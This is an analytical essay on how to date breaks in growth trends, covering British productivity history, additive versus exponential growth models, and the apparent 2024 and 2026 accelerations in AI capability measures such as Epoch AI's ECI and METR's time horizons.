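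On Crafts and Harley's figures, growth in total output rose from about 0.7 percent a year before 1760 to 1.9 percent in 1801–31, but population growth rose too. *British Economic Growth and the Business Cycle, 1700-1850* reports that later annual estimates, built up from farming, industry and services, broadly agree with their long-run rates. Using further revised data, *The sources of British economic growth since the industrial revolution* (Crafts, 2023) still finds that productivity growth was very slow to accelerate.

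An average for the whole economy can hide a take-off in a few industries. Pereira (2010), in *Localized or Generalized Growth*, ran structural-break tests on British industrial series and found that growth accelerated in most sectors, not only in cotton and iron. Such tests show that growth changed, but they don't show that the change was sudden.

*Six Centuries of British Economic Growth* (Crafts and Mills, 2016) models annual output estimates from 1270 to 1913 as a chain of straight trends on a log plot, with shocks that fade. Trend growth in output per person was zero until the 1660s, then accelerated twice, once before the Industrial Revolution and once after it. Crafts and Mills regard a large rise in the trend growth of industrial output as the hallmark of the Industrial Revolution.

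### Dating a break from wages and population

*When Did Growth Begin?* (Bouscasse, Nakamura and Steinsson, 2025) estimated English productivity from 1250 to 1870 using real wages and population. It also found an early acceleration, using different data and allowing for lasting shocks. The treatment of shocks matters because assuming that they fade makes breaks easier to find.

Their method relies on land being fixed. When the population grows, each worker has less land and wages fall. When plague kills many people, wages rise. In logarithms,

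wage = constant + productivity − α × labour

Bouscasse and colleagues estimated α by comparing wages and population before the Black Death, in the 1340s, and after it, in the 1360s. Their estimate of 0.70 means that a 1 percent fall in population raises wages by about 0.7 percent. They attribute any change in wages that population does not explain to productivity. England had almost exactly the same wages and population in 1630 as in 1300, so productivity had not grown in between. After 1630, wages and population rose together.

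To date the change, Bouscasse and colleagues let average productivity growth take three values, separated by two breaks. They fixed the second break at 1810, to represent the Industrial Revolution, and estimated the first. They began by treating every decade from 1550 to 1800 as equally likely for the first break. Given the data, the probability peaks in 1600, stays high through the 1620s and then falls.

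The table gives growth in percent per decade, with 95 percent intervals in brackets.

| Version of the model | Before 1600 | 1600 to 1810 | After 1810 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Land and labour only | 0 (−1 to 2) | 4 (2 to 9) | 19 (17 to 22) |
| With capital | 0 (−1 to 1) | 3 (1 to 5) | 16 (11 to 20) |
| With capital, and land mattering less after 1760 | 0 (−1 to 1) | 2 (1 to 4) | 5 (3 to 8) |

The last row is the preferred version. It allows for steam power, which provided energy without the land needed to feed draught animals and grow firewood. Land rents rose only modestly after 1760 while labour and capital grew very rapidly, which implies that land was becoming less important. The model's exponent on land fell from 0.54 to 0.29 by 1860. As a result, population growth pushed wages down less, so the model needs less productivity growth to explain why wages rose.

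The Industrial Revolution is a very large break in productivity in the first two rows and a fairly small one in the third, where the intervals before and after 1810 overlap. All three versions describe the same wages and population, but they differ in how much of the speed-up they attribute to productivity and how much to an escape from the limits of land.

### How firm is 1600?

In the simplest version of the model, the probability that growth began before 1680, and so before the Glorious Revolution of 1688, is 73 percent. The prior probability was 50 percent, because half the candidate decades fall before 1680, so the data favour an early start by less than 3 to 1. The fuller versions also date the start to 1600, and Bouscasse and colleagues describe the support for that date as strong.

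None of these versions allows for a gradual change. If growth rose from 0 to 4 percent a decade in 1600, the middle of the thirty decades from 1450 to 1750, the gap formula from earlier puts the best smooth quadratic within about 4 percent of the kinked line. A typical temporary disturbance to a single decade's productivity is 4 or 5 percent, and lasting disturbances add another 2 or 3 percent each decade. The record is therefore good enough to show that growth began, but probably too noisy to show that it began suddenly.

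Growth may not have been exactly zero before 1600. Kremer's world population figures for 1200 to 1500 imply productivity growth of about 0.4 percent a decade, which is well inside the interval. Within the middle period, estimated growth was 3.2 percent a decade up to 1640, 4.2 percent up to 1680 and 4.5 percent after that. This looks more like gradual acceleration than a discrete break, though the differences are small.

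The date of the first break has also been more stable than the other results, with growth starting in 1600 in all three versions of the paper. The 2021 abstract, quoted on the blog Marginal Revolution, gave growth of 4 percent a decade from 1600 to 1810. The March 2023 version gave 3 percent up to 1760 and 6 percent from 1770. The published paper gives 2 percent up to 1800 and 5 percent from 1810.

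In *Discussion of "When did Growth Begin?"* (2023), Robinson says the paper by Bouscasse and colleagues largely reaffirms the economic historian Gregory Clark's view that the change came in the 1630s or 1640s. Robinson also asks whether it is anachronistic to assume competitive markets. If employers could hold wages below what workers produced, and gradually lost that power, wages would rise without any gain in productivity. Bouscasse and colleagues reply that such a slow change would cause only a small bias. To produce all of the 4 percent growth a decade in the simplest version, the share of their marginal product that workers received would have had to more than double between 1600 and 1800. That seems too much, although a smaller change could explain part of the growth.

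Another objection concerns working time. In *Clark's Malthus delusion*, Broadberry, Campbell and colleagues (2018) criticise Clark for estimating output from daily wages while assuming that people worked the same number of days each year. Bouscasse and colleagues make the same assumption in the preferred version of their model. When they instead used a series in which days worked fell after the Black Death and later rose well above their old level, the estimated date of the break stayed at 1600 and estimated growth was slightly higher, at 3 percent and then 6 percent a decade.

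Errors in the data can create breaks too. Clark's best-known productivity series, published in 2010, falls by about 22 percent between 1540 and 1550. Bouscasse and colleagues trace the drop to a mistake that Clark later corrected.

### Growth by a constant amount

All these studies assume that an economy normally grows at a constant percentage rate, so they treat a break as a change in that rate. Philippon (2022), in *Additive Growth*, argues that productivity normally grows by a constant amount each year. If US productivity in 1947 is set to 1, it has risen by about 0.025 every year since. Growth was therefore 2.5 percent in 1947, 1.25 percent forty years later, when productivity had doubled, and 1 percent after sixty years. On Philippon's account, the slowdown in US productivity growth that has long puzzled economists needs no explanation, because a constant annual increase is a shrinking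 percentage of a rising level.

Output per worker still curves upward under this model, because higher productivity also leads to more capital per worker. But the percentage growth rate of output per worker falls towards zero.

Philippon fitted both curves to 1947–83, where they fit about equally well, and extended them to 2019. The straight line stayed close to the data and the exponential ran far too high. A simple calculation in the 2023 version of *Additive Growth* shows how long such a test needs. If growth starts at a known rate b, the exponential exceeds the straight line by e^(bt) − 1 − bt, or roughly (bt)²/2. For this gap to reach n times the measurement noise σ takes

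t ≈ √(2nσ)/b

years. With growth of 2 percent a year, noise of 1 percent and n = 2, that is ten years. With growth of 2 percent a decade, as in seventeenth-century England, it is a hundred years, and the noise was certainly larger then. This explains why Philippon found that the two models forecast about equally well for many countries before 1914.

For the postwar United States, Philippon compared rolling forecasts from an additive and an exponential model, each of which kept updating its trend. At ten years, the typical error was 4.7 percent of average productivity for the additive model and 6.4 percent for the exponential. At twenty years, the errors were 6.9 and 11.2 percent. To check whether luck could explain the additive model's smaller errors, Philippon simulated 5,000 histories in which productivity grew at a constant percentage rate, plus noise. The additive model won by 1.5 points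 in 2 percent of all the histories and in 4 percent of those in which growth happened to slow.

This is good evidence against growth at a constant percentage rate. It is weaker evidence against exponential growth whose rate fell once, perhaps in the 1970s, because the simulations did not include such a fall. If they had, the additive model would probably have won more often.

### Letting the trend drift

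Jones and colleagues compared more flexible versions of both models, using US data from 1890 to 2022 without the war years 1942–46. They used state-space models, which separate an unseen trend from noisy measurements. The additive version is

A(t) = A(t−1) + b(t) + noise, with b(t) = b(t−1) + a small shock

where A is productivity and b is the current yearly increment. In the exponential version, the logarithm of A takes the place of A, and a growth rate g takes the place of b. Each model estimates its trend from the data up to a given year and then gives a probability distribution for productivity ten years later. Jones and colleagues added up the logarithms of the probabilities that each model gave to the actual outcomes. The difference between the two totals serves as a log Bayes factor.

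The data up to 1960 were inconclusive because growth was slow before the First World War and the increments rose sharply in the 1930s, which made a straight line with a bend look much like an exponential. By the late 1960s the evidence had begun to favour the additive model. The model's weight started at a prior of only 10 percent, stayed near that level until about the 1970s, and has since been close to 100 percent, apart from a dip in the 2000s.

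Jones and colleagues slowed this updating. A difference of 3 in the log scores would normally mean odds of 20 to 1, but noisy data can easily produce a difference that large by chance, so they multiplied all differences by 0.25, which reduces those odds to about 2 to 1. Some discount is necessary because the ten-year forecasts are made every year and therefore overlap, and 0.25 may still give the differences too much weight. The simpler comparison of errors also favors the additive model, whose mean squared error is less than half the exponential model's.

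The same evidence helps explain why economists adopted the exponential model. Robert Solow's classic 1957 study used data from 1909 to 1949. When Jones and colleagues applied their procedure to only those years, the probabilities barely changed from their starting values.

Philippon found that the additive model had smaller ten-year forecast errors than the exponential model in all 23 countries with data from 1890. Its errors averaged 13 percent of average productivity, compared with 17 percent for the exponential model. In the newer study, which starts in 1950 for most countries, the additive model had smaller errors in all but one country. The exception is Ireland in the text but Greece in the accompanying table. Taiwan's productivity rose about fivefold between 1955 and 2017, in nearly a straight line, but the evidence for China was ambiguous because growth there changed abruptly around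 1980. The 23 countries are not independent tests, since many of them shared a postwar boom and a later slowdown.

### The number of breaks depends on the baseline

Suppose productivity rises from 1 to 3 over eighty years by exactly 0.025 a year. This growth never departs from an additive baseline. But average growth is 1.7 percent a year in the first forty years and 1.0 percent in the next forty, so an analyst who expects constant percentage growth will find a slowdown, and a break test may well assign it a date. If productivity instead grows by a steady 1.4 percent a year, the average yearly increment is 75 percent larger in the second forty years than in the first, so an analyst who expects constant increments will find an acceleration.

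Jones and colleagues show this in real data. They allowed each model two breaks in its trend. The additive model needed only one, a rise in the 1930s, and the date of the other remained unclear. The exponential model used both, a step up around the 1940s and a step down around the 1950s or 1960s. Even when they allowed the additive model one break and the exponential model two, the additive model's weight ended near 100 percent.

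Philippon extended the analysis to earlier centuries using British output per person and found that the yearly increment rose around 1650, 1830 and 1930. The table sets productivity in 1930 to 100. The final growth rates follow from the increments.

| Period | Added each year | Growth at the start | Growth at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1650–1830 | 0.105 | 0.35% a year | 0.2% a year |
| 1830–1930 | 0.46 | 0.94% a year | 0.5% a year |
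| 1930–2020 | 4.18 | 4.4% a year | 0.9% a year |

This history has three breaks if the baseline is additive. An analyst using an exponential baseline would need several more to describe it, because each of the three accelerations is then followed by a long slowdown.

The first English acceleration depends much less on the baseline. Philippon puts it around 1650, Crafts and Mills in the 1660s, and Bouscasse and colleagues in 1600. Productivity was roughly flat beforehand, so growth was close to zero in both percentage and absolute terms. The baseline matters much more once growth is under way.

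Another reason to doubt the size of the 1930 break, the largest in the series, is that the data switch from Britain to the United States at that point. The increment rises ninefold there. In US data alone, a standard test finds a break in 1933, but the increment rises only a little over threefold, from 0.017 to 0.057 (with productivity in 1890 as 1). Philippon says the date could lie anywhere between the late 1920s and the Second World War.

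The British figures before 1890 are also a proxy for productivity. They are calculated as if hours worked per person did not change, but historians have found that people worked more after 1770 and perhaps earlier. Some of the apparent gain after 1650 may therefore come from extra work.

### Is the line really straight?

Defenders of exponential growth can let the percentage rate fall over time. Philippon replies that an exponential whose rate economists keep revising downward is just an approximation of a straight line. That reply is fair for the last ninety years, but over four centuries the additive model's increment also has to be revised, each time upward.

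The choice of productivity measure is a more serious difficulty. The economist John Fernald's US series excludes gains from better education. Its growth rate clearly was not constant after 1947, falling by about 0.026 percentage points each year. Its yearly increments show no significant trend, which supports a straight line. But the increments also show no significant trend when Philippon raises the series to a power above 1, as a different assumption about technology requires. A straight line raised to such a power curves upward, so the two versions cannot both be straight. The data can therefore reject constant percentage growth without showing that growth is exactly additive. Jones and colleagues accept this and say they could not reject models that curve upward less strongly than an exponential.

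Philippon also offers an argument from outside the growth data. If the American speed-up of the 1930s had come twenty years earlier, productivity today would be 58 percent higher under exponential growth, because later gains would build on the earlier ones, but only 10 percent higher under additive growth. Philippon finds the first figure wildly implausible. The disagreement is about whether existing ideas make new ones proportionally more plentiful, as standard growth theory assumes, or whether new ideas simply add to the stock.

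The baseline also affects other conclusions about research. Nicholas Bloom and colleagues calculated that maintaining the regular doubling of transistors on a chip takes about 18 times as much research effort as it did in the 1970s, and concluded that research productivity had fallen 18-fold. Alexey Guzey and colleagues, whose critique Philippon cites, point out that the number of transistors added per researcher has risen enormously. Philippon thinks progress in chips has been faster than linear but slower than exponential. Jones and colleagues concede that additive growth does not explain why a growing number of researchers has failed to speed up productivity growth.

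### From straight lines to long-run acceleration

Philippon's two findings, straight lines within each period and rising increments between them, fit together in a hybrid model. In most years the increment stays the same. With a small probability p, a technology as general as electricity arrives and sets a new increment proportional to the current level of productivity. The expected increment is then

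(1 − p) × current increment + p × ξ × current level

where ξ is the average growth rate at the start of a new era. With p = 0, growth is purely additive. With p = 1, it is exponential on average. Philippon puts p at between 0.5 and 1 percent a year. Growth can therefore look linear for a century and still accelerate over several.

The choice of model makes a large difference to forecasts. With a constant population, US output in 2060 is 2.0 times its 2020 level under Philippon's exponential model (range 1.6 to 2.6) and 1.6 times under the additive model (range 1.4 to 1.8). The additive forecast assumes that no new era begins. At Philippon's values of p, the chance that at least one new era will begin by 2060 is between 18 and 33 percent, an estimate based on only three past breaks.

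## The 2024 acceleration in AI capability measures

Two measures of AI capability, the ECI and METR's time horizon, both appear to have started rising faster in 2024. Epoch AI, which produces the ECI, dates the change in that index to April 2024, when progress at the frontier went from about 8 points a year to 15. Epoch AI also fitted METR's time horizons and found a smaller speed-up, of 40 percent, in October 2024. These records are much shorter than the economic ones, but new data arrive every few months, so anyone can already check forecasts based on the data up to 2025.

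### How the two measures work

The ECI links benchmarks of different difficulty through models that have taken more than one of them. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* links about 40 benchmarks and 200 models in this way and compares the result to chess ratings. The scale's zero and unit are arbitrary, so a model that scores 150 is not 15 percent better than one that scores 130.

To find a model's time horizon, METR runs it on tasks with measured or estimated human times and fits the curve

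probability of success = 1/(1 + e^(−β(ln h − ln t)))

where t is the human time for the task, β is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and h is the time horizon. When t equals h, the exponent is zero and the probability is one-half. A horizon of two hours does not mean that the model can work for two hours, and most of the tasks involve software or research. The estimates are also rough. METR puts Claude Opus 4.5 at 320 minutes, with a 95 percent interval from 170 to 729.

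Steady progress is a straight line on a plot of the ECI, or of the logarithm of the time horizon, against time.

### The kink in April 2024

To estimate the break, Epoch AI extended its index back to December 2021 and kept only the 17 of 149 models that set a record on release. It then fitted a line with a single kink, trying 5,000 dates for the kink and choosing the one with the smallest squared error, 8 April 2024. Across 2,000 resamples of the data, the kinked line scored better than a straight one on AIC 90 percent of the time and on BIC about 80 percent of the time.

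On the original data, the difference in BIC corresponds to a Bayes factor of 5.7 to 1 in favour of the kink, which is moderate evidence. Someone who started with odds of 4 to 1 against a break would end with odds of about 1.4 to 1 in favour.

Epoch AI compared the kinked line only with a straight line, but it published the scores, so it is easy to test a smooth curve too. A quadratic fitted to the same 17 scores has a slope that rises from 6 points a year to 16. The table shows how much better the kinked line performs than each alternative.

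| Kink's lead over | AIC | BIC | AICc |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 5.2 | 3.5 | 1.5 |
| Quadratic | 2.5 | 1.6 | 0.3 |

The kinked curve ranks first on every criterion. But all three curves are within 1.5 points of each other on AICc, which corrects for the small number of data points.

The result also depends on where the record starts. Dropping the three oldest models, from December 2021 and January 2022, increases the kink's lead over the quadratic to about 9 points on AIC and 6 on AICc. The slopes before and after the kink become 4.5 and 16 points a year, so the frontier rises slowly for two years and then turns sharply upward, a shape that a quadratic fits less well.

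The case for a sudden change rather than a gradual one depends on the frontier having been flat beforehand, and the evidence for that rests largely on one uncertain score. GPT-3.5, with a score of 119, and GPT-4, with 126, were the only record-setting models released between February 2022 and the end of January 2024. The 90 percent interval for GPT-3.5 runs from 104 to 122. If its true score were near the bottom of that range, progress from 2022 to 2023 would have been faster than in any year since.

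### How stable is the date?

A kinked line also has a lower BIC than a straight line when fitted to METR's time horizons. One analyst deleted a random fifth of the record-setting models and refitted both lines, repeated this a few thousand times, and found that the kinked line still fitted better.

A critic with long experience of such regressions objected that the location of a kink is often unstable, particularly when the two slopes are similar, and expected it to move by several months. The analyst then collected the dates from the repeated fits:

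| Percentile | Date of the kink | Approximate calendar date |
|---|---|---|
| 5th | 2023.00 | start of January 2023 |
| 25th | 2024.14 | late February 2024 |
| 50th | 2024.31 | late April 2024 |
| 75th | 2024.35 | early May 2024 |
| 95th | 2024.36 | mid-May 2024 |

The critic was partly right. Most of the dates fall within three months of each other, but some are more than a year earlier, and almost none are later than May 2024.

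These percentiles still make the date look more certain than it is. Any two of the reduced datasets share most of their models, so their results are similar. For most estimates, the spread across datasets that each omit a fifth of the data is only about half the true sampling error. The exercise also treats each time horizon as exact. Epoch AI's own fit put the kink in METR's series in October 2024, five months after the 95th percentile in the table, so two reasonable analyses of the same measure can give dates further apart than the percentiles suggest.

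The date of the kink matters because people use it to identify a cause. OpenAI released its first reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini, on 12 September 2024, so a kink in October would fit the theory that reasoning models caused the speed-up. A kink in April would not fit, because no reasoning model was available then and several non-reasoning models would already lie on the steeper line. But the date is too uncertain for either estimate to be strong evidence of the cause.

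### How a new set of tasks changed the trend

In early 2026 METR replaced its original task set with a new version, Time Horizon 1.1. It added 73 tasks, removed 15 and revised 53, bringing the total from 170 to 228. The number of tasks that take people at least eight hours rose from 14 to 31. METR also moved to different testing software, though it found this accounted for little of the change in the results.

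The AI models had not changed, but the trend had:

| Period | Doubling time, old tasks | Doubling time, new tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

At the old rate for the period since 2023, horizons grow 4.6-fold in a year. At the new rate, they grow 6.9-fold.

The trend got steeper because METR's horizon estimates fell for older models and rose for newer ones. The estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35 and 57 percent, while those for GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 rose by 55 and 11 percent. The doubling time since 2019 stayed the same partly because METR did not retest GPT-2, GPT-3 or GPT-3.5 and kept their old estimates. Because the earliest estimates are unchanged, the middle ones lower and the latest ones higher, the series bends upward more than before.

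METR thinks the new tasks probably come from a slightly different range of difficulty and considers them an improvement. The new doubling time of 131 days is also within the old interval of 129 to 211 days. But METR warns that this interval describes what might happen with an entirely new set of tasks, and most of the tasks are the same in both versions. A change this large from a partial revision is therefore a little worrying.

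The newest horizons depend most on the longest tasks, and METR has timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more. It estimated the times for the other 26, which could introduce the shared error described earlier. Both versions of the data show faster growth since 2024 than over the whole period, but the size of the speed-up differs. The rate since 2024 is 1.8 times the overall rate with the old tasks and 2.2 times with the new ones, while Epoch AI's kinked line gave an increase of 40 percent.

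### Four measures and eight curves

In its April 2026 study, Epoch AI compared curves by their forecasts instead of their fits, and included the smooth curves that its earlier analysis had left out. It also added a mathematics index, built from the results of individual questions in several benchmarks, and a measure from WeirdML, a benchmark in which models submit code for machine-learning problems.

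| Measure | First cut-off | Best forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| ECI | June 2024 | separate lines for reasoning and other models |
| METR time horizon (logarithm) | January 2024 | separate lines for reasoning and other models |
| Mathematics index | September 2024 | separate lines for reasoning and other models |
| WeirdML index | January 2025 | one straight line |

For each measure, Epoch AI used an expanding window to test eight curves:

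- a single straight line
- two separate lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest
- a line with at most one kink, which the procedure included only if it lowered the BIC
- a line with an added logarithmic term, a + t(b + c ln t), which bends upward very slowly
- a quadratic
- a power law with an exponent above 1
- an exponential
- a hyperbola

Epoch AI then tested how much the ranking depended on which data were included. It removed one observation at a time, or a tenth of the data in the daily versions, and checked which curve forecast best. A curve counted as near-best if it beat the original winner in at least 5 percent of these trials. With twenty observations, one trial is enough, so a curve can qualify because of the result of leaving out a single AI model, which is a sensible standard when one release can decide the ranking.

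On the first three measures, reasoning models started from a higher level and improved two to three times as fast as other models. Several accelerating curves also forecast well, so the new growth rate remains uncertain.

This is better evidence of a speed-up than the 17-point fit, because the curves were tested on data they were not fitted to. It is weaker evidence about the shape of the speed-up. The six-month horizon covers every release within six months of the cut-off, so a typical forecast is only about three months ahead. Over three months, slopes of 8 and 15 points a year differ by less than 2 points, and a kink and a quadratic differ by even less. The first cut-off for the ECI is also two months later than the estimated break, so the test on that measure could show which curves adapted quickly to faster progress, but not whether any of them would have predicted it.

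Epoch AI also did not allow any of the five smooth curves to bend downward, and none of the eight candidates levels off at a ceiling. The study can therefore be used to distinguish steady progress from faster progress, but could not be used to identify the early part of an S-curve.

### Why WeirdML looks different

Epoch AI suggests that WeirdML shows no acceleration because models get only five attempts to submit working code and cannot use outside tools. AI companies have not focused their recent training on these conditions. The other three measures are heavily weighted toward programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer. This makes it easy to use reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many solutions and is rewarded for the correct ones. Progress may not have accelerated as much in work that is harder to check.

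Another possible explanation is that newer benchmarks may exaggerate recent gains in the ECI. WeirdML uses the same problems throughout, so it would not have this fault. But we can't tell from WeirdML alone whether the other benchmarks are flawed or WeirdML tests something unusual.

The simplest explanation is a lack of data, since WeirdML has only about a year of results from before the first reasoning models. If its pace had doubled from 7 to 14 points a year in September 2024, and the record continued for another year and a half, a single straight line could still stay within about 2 points of the true trend throughout. With ordinary noise in the scores, the test might easily miss a speed-up as large as the one in the ECI. WeirdML is therefore only weak evidence against a general acceleration.

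### A change in models or a change in time?

The winning curve in the April study uses separate lines for two kinds of model, which is not quite the same as a break in time. Separate lines mean that a new kind of model arrived and improved faster while the old kind kept improving at its earlier pace. A single kinked line would mean that all progress changed pace on a certain date. The predictions from these two accounts can differ only when companies are releasing both kinds of model.

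Reasoning models were clearly ahead for about five months, from September 2024 to February 2025. In December 2024, o1 scored about 143, while the best new non-reasoning model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, scored about 135. This supports a difference in level between the two types.

The difference in pace is less clear. In Epoch AI's later data, the first five record-setting non-reasoning models improved by about 2.3 points a year, and the next five, from September 2024 to February 2025, by about 9.5. Non-reasoning models therefore seem to have sped up too, as we would expect if the break came at a point in time, but not if the change was confined to reasoning models. Each slope comes from only five scores, with errors of several points, so this evidence is only suggestive.

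A change that affected both reasoning and non-reasoning models could explain the acceleration. Epoch AI points out that, within a few months, companies used more reinforcement learning after the initial training, spent more computing power on each answer, and taught models to produce long chains of reasoning. Only the last of these changes defines a reasoning model, so the other two could have affected both types.

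Figures from Anthropic support the idea that heavier reinforcement learning came first. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published the company's record of pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of training and before any reinforcement learning. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese summary of the post, gives some of the numbers, with capability on Anthropic's own version of the ECI:

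| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | about the same for all three | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | | 133 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | | 140 |
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

(The losses of the two companies are not comparable, because each measures them on its own text.)

The October 2024 update of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which many people call Claude 3.6 Sonnet, scores 3 points higher than the version released four months earlier, a pace of about 9 points a year. Neither version is a reasoning model, and they have nearly the same loss, so the gain did not come from better pretraining. o1 scores 15.5 points higher than GPT-4o with the same loss, which is about a year's progress at the faster rate. GPT-4.5 had much better pretraining than either but scored lower than o1.

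Greater use of reinforcement learning is a plausible cause of the speed-up, and the evidence for it does not come from the shape of the trend. This makes a real change in 2024 more believable, but it does not show that the change was sudden, because companies could have increased their use of reinforcement learning gradually.

It also leaves open how long the faster pace should last. One argument is that reinforcement learning started as a small share of training and grew quickly until it rivalled pretraining in scale. This catching-up can happen only once, so if it caused the speed-up, progress should eventually return to its old rate, staying less than a year ahead of the old trend. Neither a kink nor a quadratic describes a temporary speed-up like this. The frontier on the ECI has kept up the faster pace for two years, with no sign so far of slowing.

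### Did hindsight help the winning curve?

Epoch AI chose the split after reasoning models had appeared. This gives the split an advantage, because nobody has added splits for the other innovations that might have changed the trend but did not, such as models that accept images or much longer documents.

However, the advantage is smaller than for a break date chosen from the data. OpenAI presented o1-preview as a new kind of model on the day it came out, so a forecaster could have started a separate line at once, but would have needed a second reasoning model to estimate the line's slope. The second reasoning model to set a record on the ECI was o1, in December 2024, so a forecaster could have used the split to make predictions from then on.

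The curve with an optional kink is a useful comparison because the procedure had to find the kink's date from the data before each cut-off. The split forecast better, partly because its date was chosen with hindsight and partly because it can jump to a new level, which the kinked line cannot do. A fairer test would let both curves jump, or include splits based on several innovations that looked important when they were new.

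In its September 2026 analysis, Epoch AI counts every model released after GPT-4.5, which came out in early 2025, as a reasoning model, including some that do not reason, such as GPT-4.1. Those non-reasoning models set no records, so the choice does not alter the frontier. But because the classification after GPT-4.5 depends only on release date, we cannot use later data to tell whether the type of model or the date mattered.

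### Forecasts from 2025 against the models of 2026

The 17-point record ended in December 2025, so the models released since then test the curves against data that could not have influenced their fit. The table extends the straight line, the kink and the quadratic from the earlier comparison.

| Model | Release | Score | Straight line | Kink | Quadratic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 Pro | 23 April 2026 | 161.7 | 155.5 | 160.9 | 161.1 |
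| Claude Fable 5 | 9 June 2026 | 162.5 | 156.9 | 162.9 | 163.4 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 9 November 2026 | 174 | 161.5 | 169.4 | 171.1 |

The straight line is 6 points too low in the spring and more than 12 points too low in November, so a constant rate of progress since 2021 no longer describes the index reasonably well.

The other two curves did very well until June, but both were too low in November. The quadratic was slightly closer in November, but it is quite sensitive to the starting date. Leaving out the three oldest models makes it bend more sharply and give 167 for Fable 5 and 177 for Fable 5.2, both too high, but hardly changes the kink. These forecasts are good evidence that the faster pace lasted, but they do little to settle whether it began with a break or a smooth acceleration.

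### How unusual is a score of 174?

Epoch AI's latest trend line starts with the first reasoning models in September 2024 and rises by 14 points a year. It typically misses the scores of the 13 record-setting models up to June 2026 by only 1.2 points. Adding a quadratic term reduces the squared error by just a tenth, too little to justify another parameter under AIC. There was therefore no sign of further acceleration between September 2024 and June 2026.

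Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). Two days later, Epoch AI gave it a score of 174 in its newsletter, *The Epoch Brief*. The trend line was at 168 that day, which puts Fable 5.2 about five months ahead of the trend. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, released about a week later, roughly tied with Fable 5.2.

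How surprising Fable 5.2's score of 174 is depends on how much one trusts the published scores. Epoch AI's 90 percent interval for a new frontier model on that date runs from 164 to 174, so Fable 5.2 is at the upper edge. The interval is wide because it allows for errors in the index itself. If the published scores were exact, it would be only about 165 to 170, and 174 would be far outside it.

There are reasons to be cautious about the result. Several leading models came out during the autumn, and the best of several is more likely to reach the edge of an interval than any one of them. The scale may also have shifted. Lee reported a score of 166 for GPT-6 Astra, but the newsletter listed it at 169. A shift of 3 points would account for half the gap between Fable 5.2 and the trend. The tie with GPT-6.2 Astra helps rule out a fluke in one company's results, but not a fault in the benchmarks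 used to test both models.

A single score at the end of a series also strongly affects the result. Adding Fable 5.2 to the 13 earlier models moves the quadratic from slightly behind the straight line on AIC to more than 8 points ahead. A second kink in the summer of 2026 would fit about as well as the quadratic. An analyst who would have reported steady progress in October could therefore have announced another acceleration in November.

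The earlier forecasts for a year after December 2025 were about 169 from the kinked line and about 175 from a more strongly curved quadratic. Fable 5.2's score is closer to the second. But a kinked line with a later slope of 18 points a year, the top of Epoch AI's interval, would have reached about 172. The new score makes continuing acceleration more likely, but it is far from conclusive.

### Is there a second break in 2026?

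A more recent claim of a break uses a different measure, pretraining loss, which OpenAI published for 13 of its models in November 2026. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fitted two lines to the data, leaving out an internal OpenAI model. The logarithm of perplexity, a standard form of the loss, fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast.

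This break is much larger than the one in the ECI, but the same questions apply. The fit estimates two slopes and a date from about a dozen models. Because it allows only one kink, it cannot show whether the change was sudden or rule out a smaller change in 2024.

The slow decline in pretraining loss before 2026 fits the account of 2024 given above. If reinforcement learning drove that acceleration, it should have raised capability scores without changing pretraining loss. Kaplan notes that one drawback of using loss to set limits on AI development is that it leaves out the gains from the second stage of training. For the same reason, a sevenfold change in the rate at which loss falls does not imply an equal change in the rate at which capability improves.

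Better pretraining should still raise capability somewhat, so the 2026 break is a possible cause of the high scores in November. Anthropic's data offer some support for this. Kaplan's charts include three unreleased models, from August, September and November 2026. According to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese news report, the November model has a much lower loss than its predecessors and a markedly higher capability score than Fable 5.2.

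The ECI's frontier includes only released models and dates them by release, so the trend can also bend when companies change how long they wait to release a model. If they began releasing models three months sooner after training, the frontier would rise by an extra 3.5 points at the current pace, even if research had not sped up. Dating models by when training finished would avoid the problem, but companies seldom publish those dates.

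The available measures may soon limit what anyone can conclude. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, warn that the abilities most relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure. Hong tested six models, including the two with the highest ECI scores, on real tasks from Epoch AI's work, and none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. A break in the index is a break in benchmark performance, and the pace of improvement at ordinary work could have changed at a different time or not at all.

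## Exponential, faster and S-shaped forecasts of AI time horizons

Forecasters have drawn three kinds of curve through METR's time horizons. Some expect the horizon to keep doubling at a constant rate, some expect each doubling to take less time than the last, and others expect growth to level off. They all used nearly the same measurements and had published their curves by February 2026, so we can check each curve against later measurements.

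### METR's exponential

METR introduced the time horizon in March 2025. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, tested 13 models on 170 tasks and found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months for six years, from a few seconds to about 50 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. They also fitted a straight line and a hyperbola to the horizon in minutes. METR's results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, reports that the exponential fits much better than either.

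A straight line was bound to fit poorly, because adding the same number of minutes each year cannot take a series from seconds to most of an hour without large errors at one end. The hyperbola's poor fit in METR's comparison is good evidence against sharp acceleration but only weak evidence against mild acceleration. On the simplest hyperbola (B = 1), a quantity doubles whenever the time left to infinity halves, so ten doublings in six years would cut the time left about a thousandfold, to a couple of days. A hyperbola with B close to zero bends much less and could fit the same points about as well as the exponential does.

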